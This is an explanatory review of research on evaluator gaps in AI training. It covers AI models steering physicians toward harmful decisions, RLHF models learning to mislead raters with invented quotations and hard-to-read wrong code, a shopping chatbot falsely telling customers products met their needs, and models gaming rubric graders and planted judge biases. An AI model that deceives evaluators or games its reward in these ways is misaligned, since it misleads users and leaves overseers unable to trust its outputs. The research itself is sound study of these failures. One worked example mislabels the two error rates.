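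In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) had 225 physicians make decisions about anonymised cases in neurocritical care, the field they all worked in. Each physician used the same AI model under two conditions, one with instructions to steer them towards the correct options and one with instructions to steer them towards harmful ones, as established by a consensus of experts. The harmful instructions raised the rate of harmful decisions from 2% to 49%, and clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model. Two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

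This result weakens the case that hiring experts will close the evaluator gap. However, the physicians were making decisions in conversation with the model rather than grading its work. A grader who sees two conflicting recommendations side by side at least knows that one of them may be wrong.

Evaluators can also lose track of where their own judgment came from. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Following the agent was not an error, since both options were defensible.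 But people who evaluate results they produced with an AI system may be checking its reasoning against arguments they took from it.

### Correct work marked wrong

Evaluators also reject correct work. The cautious answers in Hosking's study are one example, and an attention check in the same study is another. The researchers sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question from the one on the screen. Raters correctly scored these misplaced answers below the alternative more than 97% of the time. But they also marked them as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and then find errors to match it.

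The 97% also shows that an attention check can establish little. Almost everyone notices an answer to the wrong question, but the people in Wu's experiment noticed only 9% of the swaps between two answers to the same question.

The reference answers can be wrong too. Harvey and colleagues note that label errors in widely used benchmarks have distorted measurements of how well models perform. If the expert who wrote the answer key got a hard problem wrong, a grader who follows the key will mark a model's correct answer wrong. As models become better than the people who write the answer keys, disagreement with the key becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong.

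A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of mistake affect training. Suppose an evaluator gives 1 to every output they accept and 0 to the rest. Let $a$ be the share of the model's outputs that are correct, $f$ the false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts) and $m$ the share of correct outputs that they reject. The average reward is

$$a(1-m) + (1-a)f = f + a(1 - m - f)$$

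If the evaluator accepts 30% of wrong outputs ($m = 0.3$) and rejects 20% of correct ones ($f = 0.2$), each extra percentage point of accuracy raises the average reward by half a point. As long as $m + f$ is below 1, both kinds of mistake weaken the incentive to be correct but don't reverse it.

This holds only if the error rates are the same for every style of answer. If the evaluator instead accepts 60% of assertive wrong answers and only 50% of cautious correct ones, the assertive wrong answers receive more reward on average. Hosking and colleagues found that raters do miss more errors in assertive answers and wrongly reject more cautious ones, but these shifts reverse the incentive only if they are large.

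### From blind spot to trained behaviour

In most of these studies, the misleading outputs did not come from training on evaluators' judgments. Hosking and colleagues produced the assertive tone with an instruction, Sabour and colleagues wrote the hidden objective into the adviser's prompt, and the imitation models learned their confident style by copying ChatGPT. Such experiments can show that an evaluator would accept a certain kind of bad output, but not that training would lead a model to produce it.

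Training can exploit a blind spot only if the model at least occasionally produces outputs with the flaws that evaluators miss. The people who supply the training labels must share the blind spot, and the reward model must learn it from their choices. The faulty outputs must also score higher than the honest ones the model could produce instead. Suppose an evaluator accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that can solve the problem will usually get more reward by doing so. A model that can't solve it can raise its reward only by finding the kinds of wrong answer that the evaluator accepts more often. The same blind spot could therefore do much more damage on hard tasks than on easy ones.

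Hosking and colleagues looked for signs of an effect by comparing existing models. They found that Llama 2 was more assertive than Command, even when raters judged their answers equally good. Llama 2's developers had trained it with reinforcement learning on human feedback, while Command's developers had fine-tuned it on preference scores without reinforcement learning. But different companies built the two models with different data, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

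Shin makes the stronger claim that a gap between promises and behaviour is inevitable when the reward depends only on text. Shin argues that among policies with equal reward, some serve the user better than others. This shows that such a reward doesn't depend on whether the agent follows the procedure, but it doesn't show that skipping the procedure earns more reward. Shin's other experiments suggest that convenience matters too. Removing the tools for delegating work raised compliance from 0% to 75%, and a single correcting message restored compliance in all 30 sessions where Shin tried one under the default instructions.

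A low error rate among evaluators doesn't prove safety either. Most of these studies used ordinary outputs or ones the researchers designed, but strong optimisation can make a rare kind of output common, as it did with the 2% of bad answers in Gans's example. Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing strong optimisation by selecting the best of 4,096 sycophantic answers, but they started from a model instructed to agree. A direct test requires training a model on the reward in question and comparing how often people misjudge its answers before and after training, on questions with known answers, as Wen and colleagues did.

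## A training experiment on misleading people, and its re-examination

In a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Wen and colleagues found that people approved more of the models' answers after RLHF, but hardly any more of the answers were correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025) and found that the training had left out most of the information needed to answer the reading questions.

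Most earlier studies of misleading models produced the behaviour on purpose, through instructions, malicious training examples or rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training would also produce it. They call misleading behaviour that arises this way "U-Sophistry", with U for "unintended". Much of the later dispute is about whether their training was ordinary.

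### Two tasks and three training rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each question originally had four answer options, and three to five people with no time limit had established the correct one. The researchers kept only the correct option and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice.

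The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. The model had to write a Python program, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

For the reading task, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on 2,148 reference solutions. Both models had 7 billion parameters. The researchers then trained them with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using three different rewards.

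Two of the rewards were for the reading task. The task-specific reward came from a model trained on 8,525 human judgments of answers and arguments, which an earlier study had collected without a time limit. The general reward came from a model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, which cover all kinds of requests.

For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often. People's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with this reward, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts, but only 0.49 with actual correctness.

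### How people judged the answers

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After each person had made ten practice judgments, the researchers dismissed those who did badly, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and kept 35. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mostly engineering and computer science students, dismissed those who cheated or were careless, and kept 10. The final evaluators were therefore probably harder to mislead than the people who applied.

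Evaluators on the reading task had three minutes per question, with the passage on the screen. A 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so they could look for relevant parts but not read the whole passage. Evaluators on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. They used a five-point scale from 0% to 100% to report their confidence that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

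The evaluators judged both models' outputs on 250 questions per task without knowing which model had written each output. No evaluator saw the same question twice. The researchers calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong, so a rise can't be due to the trained model failing on different questions.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
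|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the general reward, it went from about 52% to about 50%, the score expected from guessing between two options. The evaluators were not much more accurate, and they did worse than chance on answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward.

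The first two rows of the table show roughly which outputs received the extra approval. If correctness stays the same, approving one more output always raises the approval rate, but it raises the error rate if the output is wrong and lowers it if the output is correct. In programming, approval and error rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, error rose by much more than approval. As a share of all answers, evaluators approved about 10.8 percentage points more wrong answers and about 4.8 points fewer correct ones.

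The error rate rose for 71% of reading evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward, and 90% of programming evaluators, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each of the reading results. Evaluators didn't put in less effort with the trained model either. Reading evaluators used their full three minutes with both models, and programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

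As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. Much of the effect therefore came from the imperfect rewards, not from reinforcement learning alone. In the reading task, though, the true reward depended only on the chosen option, so the model was not rewarded for arguing well. Its arguments were often unconvincing, which led evaluators to choose "unsure", and this counted as rejection.

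### What changed in the outputs

In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was often nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics about gains to the British economy, presented as quotations. The evaluator, who had the passage on the same screen, wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained model also selected real quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer. It contradicted itself less often than the starting model, which sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

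After training, the programming model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that the evaluators' tests and the tests used for the reward were both easy, so learning to pass the reward tests prepared the model to pass the evaluators' tests.

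The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. In one case, the starting model put its logic in a short separate function, where the evaluator could see the mistake. The trained model wrote nested loops, and its program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program. Evaluators also tended to look for code that might read past the end of a list, and the trained model wrote less of it.

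Wen and colleagues then tried to use the model's internal activity to detect wrong outputs, with a small classifier called a probe. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had used such a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appears in the prompt. Their probe scored 99.3% on a measure where 50% is chance. Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method and searched over many settings, but it did little better than chance on their own models.

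One possible reason is that a sleeper agent has two modes of behaviour, and a probe can detect which is active. A model trained by RLHF may not have two such modes. If it can't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, its internal activity may not differ between them, in which case no probe could separate them.

### The missing passages

The re-examination started as an attempt to extend the experiment to AI feedback. Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the general reward and, as in the original paper, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But about 98% of each trained model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time. A model that always picks the same letter is right about half the time, whatever the passage.

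The code cut each prompt to fewer than 500 tokens, so the model saw less than a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each passage and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened passages in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set did not. These figures are an AI system's estimates, but GPT-4o chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time when it had the full passage.

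The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the passage, so they couldn't detect invented quotations. The original paper lists these inputs in an appendix table, but doesn't discuss the missing passage or mention that the policy's passages were cut.

The reward model did not see the passage, which is an extreme case of partial observation. It would make mistakes even if every human judgment it learned from was correct, so much of the fault in training was reward-model error rather than the evaluator gap. The final human evaluation did measure the evaluator gap, and it showed that outputs trained to satisfy a grader without the passage also misled people who had the passage but little time.

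In the control, which rewarded correctness directly, correctness on the reading task rose, presumably with the same shortened passages. This complicates the argument that the policy could not learn to answer correctly. The policy must have had some useful information, perhaps from the wording of the options. The absence of the passage from the reward model's input may therefore have mattered more than the cuts to the policy's copy.

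### Rerunning the experiment with full stories

Chandna and colleagues made three main changes. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), and rewrote the prompts so that the policy had to reason before answering. In the new prompts, they also described a system that marks whether each quotation matches the passage, and told the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't match.

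Accuracy rose from 49% before RLHF to 72% after it, while the training reward also rose. To see how much the full passages contributed, the researchers ran an ablation, repeating the experiment with that change undone. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's passages and again withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

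| Passages | Model and prompts | Accuracy after training | Reward up, accuracy down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | Original | About 50% | Yes |
| Cut | New | Near chance | No |
| Full | New | 72% | No |
| Full | Original | Not tested | Not tested |

The comparison between the second and third rows is good evidence that the missing passages prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. But the reward hacking had already stopped in the second row, where the passages were still missing, so restoring them doesn't explain why it stopped. The new model or the new prompts must have been enough to stop it, and Chandna and colleagues didn't test these separately. Their summary attributes the reward hacking in their simulation entirely to the missing information, which their own ablation contradicts. They could not have used the original model to complete the table, because Llama 2 accepts at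 most 4,096 tokens and the average passage is longer.

Chandna and colleagues count reward hacking only when the training reward rises and accuracy falls, though people can also become easier to mislead while accuracy stays flat, which is roughly what the original paper reported. The model in the ablation may have become more convincing without becoming more accurate, but nobody asked people to judge its answers or those of the model trained on full passages.

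The rise to 72% may also overstate how much RLHF taught the model. A model of Llama 3.1's generation should score above 49% on two-option questions when it has the full passage, and the researchers attribute the low starting point mostly to limited fine-tuning. RLHF may partly have brought out an ability the model already had.

They reran only one of the three settings. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and their academic budget allowed only one run at a time. They argue that the task-specific reward has the same problem, because its reward model never saw the passages either, but they did not retrain a model with it.

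For programming, they inspected only the data and code. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. The length limit could have encouraged dense programs, which would be harder for people to read. However, the researchers said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

### The reply

The version posted in December 2025 includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, the original researchers. They write that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, which they describe as a "model organism", a model built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. They say they hadn't told the model to deceive people, fine-tuned it on deception or rewarded deception as such. In their view, the flaws in the rewards also differed enough from the weaknesses of real evaluators for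 the effect on people to count as unintended. They add that intention is a matter of degree.

They also defend the set-up as realistic. Popular reinforcement learning software commonly cuts long inputs short, and the leading AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others may not. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document, and they note that judges in earlier experiments also could not read the whole passage.

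The reply is more convincing about intention than about realism. Developers who cut inputs to save memory don't intend to mislead anyone, but a model trained that way could still learn to mislead people. However, a reward model that can't see the passage doesn't imitate a hurried reader well, because a hurried reader can at least look up a quotation. The judges in the earlier experiments also had help, such as a debate between two models and a tool that verified quotations. The original paper describes its method as "a standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasts it with studies that induce misleading behaviour deliberately. Readers would not have guessed from this that the reward model scored arguments about a text it never received.

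### What survives

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat or dispute the human measurements, so those still stand. They also accept that optimising for human feedback can create incentives to mislead. The original experiment shows that training on a flawed reward can make wrong answers more convincing to people whose judgments weren't used in training, even when they have information that the reward model lacked.

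The claim that RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more correct is much weaker. It held when the reward model did not have the passage and the policy had only a fraction of it. With full passages, a newer model and newer prompts, RLHF made the model considerably more accurate. Both results fit the idea that a policy learns to persuade when it can't find the right answer or the grader can't recognise it. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary RLHF or how large the effect is.

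The programming result is less affected by the criticism but is a less direct test of RLHF. The reward came from two automatic tests, which the researchers chose to resemble people's checks, rather than from a reward model trained on human preferences. The result is good evidence that a policy can exploit shallow checking. How well it represents RLHF depends on whether a reward model trained on programmers' verdicts would be equally shallow.

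Greater accuracy would not rule out the problem either. Suppose that training on full passages raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, but also raised the false positive rate from 46.7% to 70.2%, as the general reward did in the original experiment. Wrong answers that people accept would fall from about 24% of all answers to about 20%, but people would catch only 30% of the model's mistakes instead of 53%. Nobody has measured the false positive rate for a model trained on full passages, so the rerun doesn't show whether its remaining mistakes became harder to notice.

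Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' time or skill, and asked them only whether each output was correct. So it is also unclear how much of the effect would remain if evaluators had half an hour per passage or had to mark the sentence that supports the answer.

### Later tests with people

No published study appears to have repeated the human evaluation with the corrected training. Later experiments often use AI judges instead, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) does for mathematics problems.

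The closest test with people is in *RLHS*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues at Princeton, which involved 200 participants and a chatbot that gives shopping advice. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features that was hidden from the customer. The researchers trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on the preferences of a larger language model that played the customer. The simulated customer rated the conversation straight away in one version, and only after finding out whether the product met its requirements in the other.

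Participants then shopped with one of the two chatbots, rated it, learned whether their purchase met the requirement they had been given, and rated it again. True utility in the table is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
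|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots nearly the same immediate ratings, although the first chatbot's customers would have done better on average by buying nothing. In one example, a similar model trained on immediate ratings told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options were 8K, when none were.

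This experiment avoids one weakness of the reading task because only the evaluator lacked information. The chatbot had the product table and could usually have given a true answer. The result suggests that a policy can learn to mislead even when it has access to the truth. But the training feedback came from an AI system, and the researchers designed the task to hide information from the evaluator. The human study compared two ways of training and didn't include the chatbot as it was before training, so it can't show how much either method changed people's ability to spot a false claim.

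## Training experiments with AI graders, constitutions and rubrics

The shopping chatbots in the *RLHS* experiment learned from another language model's ratings. Many developers now train this way because an AI model can grade every answer written during training, which would take people far too long. But AI graders also make mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit these just as it learns to exploit people's.

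### Constitutional AI

The best-known early version of AI feedback comes from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels for harmfulness with 16 short written principles and a language model that applied them. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests. In the first stage:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to elicit something harmful. Asked for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
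2. The researchers ask the model to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle. It writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it now advises against the hacking.
4. After four rounds of critique and revision, they fine-tune a fresh model on the revised answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.

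The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were still usually less harmful than the original answers. For large models, skipping the critiques made no noticeable difference. The researchers kept them because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

The second stage worked like RLHF, except that an AI model made some of the comparisons. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each of about 183,000 prompts. A separate "feedback model" read both answers and a randomly chosen principle, then picked the better answer in a multiple-choice question. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the label. The researchers combined these labels with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, fitted a reward model to all of them, and trained the policy on its scores. Errors in the reward model could still make the training reward differ from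 the feedback model's judgments.

When Bai and colleagues had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing between answers, it gave almost every choice a probability close to 0% or 100%, and the policy learned to give more extreme answers. They got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.4 and a 99% preference to about 4.6, so the limit leaves the policy much less to gain from any single feature that the feedback model favors. Policies that trained for too long still became harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. The researchers call this Goodharting.

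Crowd workers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels, at a similar level of helpfulness. The comparison was not entirely fair, because these workers were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one. The workers who had earlier supplied the human labels simply picked the less harmful answer, which probably taught the models trained on their labels to be evasive. The result is good evidence that developers can change a written principle more easily than a large set of old labels, but weaker evidence that the AI judged harm better than people did.

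Anthropic has used versions of this method since 2023. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons for them. Anthropic says Claude uses this constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, which can then train later models. In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't report how accurate the rankings are, and it warns of a gap between its intentions and its models' behavior.

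*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains why it mostly avoids checklists. It gives the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. A model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't serve the person might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. The document also acknowledges that violations of rules are easier to identify. An AI grader that applies a broad document has to use more judgment, so its own biases have more influence on the reward.

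### What an AI grader can and cannot fix

An AI grader eases the shortage of time more than it eases the other three limits on human evaluators. It can read in seconds a passage that the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment didn't have time to finish. It also doesn't get tired or bored, which helps with attention, but it can still overlook things. The AI judges in Jha's study reversed many of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, which a careful reader would rarely do.

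An AI grader still observes only part of what happened unless the developers show it more, but it can at least read the complete log of a long task.

AI graders vary in expertise, and a grader that learned from much the same data as the policy may share its misconceptions. Wang and colleagues write in their survey of reward hacking that the training signal also inherits the grader's blind spots and its preferences about language, and that the policy can learn to satisfy those preferences.

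*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a tutorial, describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as biased but not very noisy. This understates human bias, since people share a bias towards assertive answers, among others. But the contrast matters for training, because a policy can more easily learn a mistake that a single grader rewards every time.

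### Length and self-preference

AI judges used to have a reputation for favouring long answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that this bias has almost disappeared in the 21 judges it tested. The largest bias was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 of the judges were below 0.005. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which distinguishes padding from useful detail, finds more variation. Llama and two other judges clearly preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones. When the longer answer was the only complete one, all five judges usually chose it. Developers therefore can't assume they know which way a judge is biased, or that a small bias on ordinary answers will stay small when a model is trained to score well with that judge.

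AI judges also favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with criteria that a program could check, which left no room for differences of taste. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark it as passing if they had written the answer themselves. Combining several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

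In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did, even without being told who had written them. Revealing the names reduced the bias by about 8%. The judges therefore seem to favour the kind of answer they would write, whether or not they recognise it as theirs. This is a particular concern when a company uses one of its models to train the next, because the new model may earn reward for sounding like the old one.

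### Scoring by rubric

Much recent training uses rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria, usually written for a single prompt. The grader decides whether each criterion holds for the response. Let $g_k$ be 1 if it judges that criterion $k$ holds and 0 if not, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. The reward is

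$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a rubric has a weight of 5 for naming the right diagnosis, 3 for listing three symptoms, and −2 for making a false statement. An answer that names the diagnosis but lists no symptoms earns 5 points for the diagnosis and 2 for containing nothing false, so it scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the grader wrongly credits it with the symptoms too, it scores 1.

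A rubric can supply some of the expertise that the grader lacks, because checking whether an answer mentions a fact is easier than knowing that it should. But the criteria can describe a good answer strangely. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. It rewards the correct age range, but also the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two uses each of two synonymous medical terms. Another criterion rewards brevity. The rubric comes from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics that software generated from reference answers.

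In this kind of training, the grader's score is the reward, with no separate reward model in between. Any difference between the reward and actual quality is therefore an evaluator gap, which can arise either because the grader misapplies the rubric or because the rubric omits something that matters.

### Weak and strong graders

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI measured the two sources separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) on either about 12,500 medical prompts or about 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt without seeing the rubric, and training favoured the answers that scored above the group's average.

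One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger but more expensive to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on training, then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Since only the grader differed, any disagreement came from how each grader applied the rubrics.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models rejected:

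$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

where $N$ is 1 for a newly credited criterion and $J$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejected it.

| | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training (medicine / science) | 82.9% / 75.8% | 92.1% / 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
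| HealthBench score (start → peak → end) | 0.214 → 0.293 → 0.277 | 0.214 → 0.319 → 0.316 |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. The HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then fell. The paper reports the loss as 25% of the earlier gain, but its figures give about 19%. The policy still ended well above its starting score on HealthBench and with the panel, so it learned something useful from the weak grader before exploitation became dominant. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, scored higher with the panel, but their exploitation rates rose by about as much.

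Before training, the weak grader had a false positive rate of 10.3% on medical answers. This rate is not comparable with the 65%, so the two figures do not show that training raised the error rate from 10.3% to 65%. The 10.3% is the share of all the grader's judgments, including its many correct rejections, in which it gave credit that a majority of the panel rejected. The 65% is the share of new credits that the panel rejected unanimously.

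A rough calculation gives a fairer starting point. According to the panel, the untrained model satisfied about 29% of the medical rubrics by weight. If that also holds for the sample behind the 10.3%, adding the 10.3% of criteria the weak grader falsely credited and subtracting the 6.8% it falsely rejected means it credited about 33% in total. Nearly a third of its credits were then already wrong before training, which is much closer than 10.3% to the 39% at the first check.

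The rate can also rise because fewer correct credits are left to earn. As a policy learns the criteria it can easily satisfy, a larger share of the remaining criteria are ones it can only appear to satisfy. New credits also over-represent borderline cases, where the grader accepts one answer and rejects a similar one 25 steps later. This may partly explain why the strong grader's rate never came close to zero.

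### How the graders went wrong

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 false credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. The errors fell into three types of similar size:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion requires three symptoms, for example, and the grader accepts two.
- **Treating something implicit as explicit (34.6%).** The answer never makes the required statement, but the grader infers it from the context.
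- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer covers the right topic or a related concept, but doesn't make the specific claim.

The grader was explicitly instructed to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part of it, so many of these mistakes came from careless reading rather than a lack of medical knowledge. Giving the grader too much to do at once doesn't seem to explain them. It normally judged the whole rubric at once, but when the researchers had graders judge each criterion separately, their agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

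The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy apparently produced more and more answers of the kind that graders misjudge anyway, rather than discovering a special trick. The mix may also have looked more uniform than it was because the same model explained every error.

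Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This difference usually shrinks as the policy learns what good answers contain. In all four runs, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak grader's score kept rising until about the end of training.

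### When the rubric is the problem

Even a grader that applied every criterion perfectly could reward the wrong thing. The researchers took the medical policy trained with the strong grader and had the panel's three models compare its answers with those of the original model. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

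| Rating without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

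Because the policy isn't shown the rubric, writing more can raise its expected reward. Suppose an extra claim has a probability $p$ of satisfying a criterion with weight $w$, and a probability $q$ of violating one with weight $v$. Adding it raises the expected reward whenever $pw > qv$. If the rubric puts hardly any weight on penalising errors, even adding a claim that is probably irrelevant and possibly false raises the expected reward. The untrained model could already write what the rubrics rewarded when given them. On medical prompts, the panel scored it 0.25 without the rubric and 0.75 with it, while the best score from training with the weak grader was 0.38.

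Longer answers contained more false claims, but mainly because they contained more claims. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of presence criteria an answer satisfied. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics to test the explanation.

The judges without the rubric weren't neutral either. Their instructions were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. They also rated conciseness. The comparison is therefore a good test of what the rubrics left out, but the 78.4% would probably have been lower with less pointed instructions. On HealthBench prompts, where the trained model's answers were shorter, the same kind of judges preferred the original model's answers in only 57% of the cases with a clear winner.

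A stronger grader still helped. With the strong grader, overall quality fell less than half as much as with the weak one in medicine, and about a fifth as much in science. But the strong-grader run's HealthBench score rose by almost half, even though most judges who weren't given the rubric preferred the original model. A higher score on one rubric-based test therefore doesn't prove that training on a different one improved the answers.

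Developers can try to repair the rubrics before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses an adversarial process to find and fix their defects. But listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, researchers can't be sure which of a grader's biases caused a problem, because a grader has many and nobody knows the true reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added a bias of their own. One AI judge scored each answer by the rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a feature they had chosen. The bonus was large, since the researchers counted an answer as successful if its rubric score was above 0.5.

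The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a particular structure. The researchers trained Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) with one feature at a time, on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature while the rubric score stayed flat or fell.

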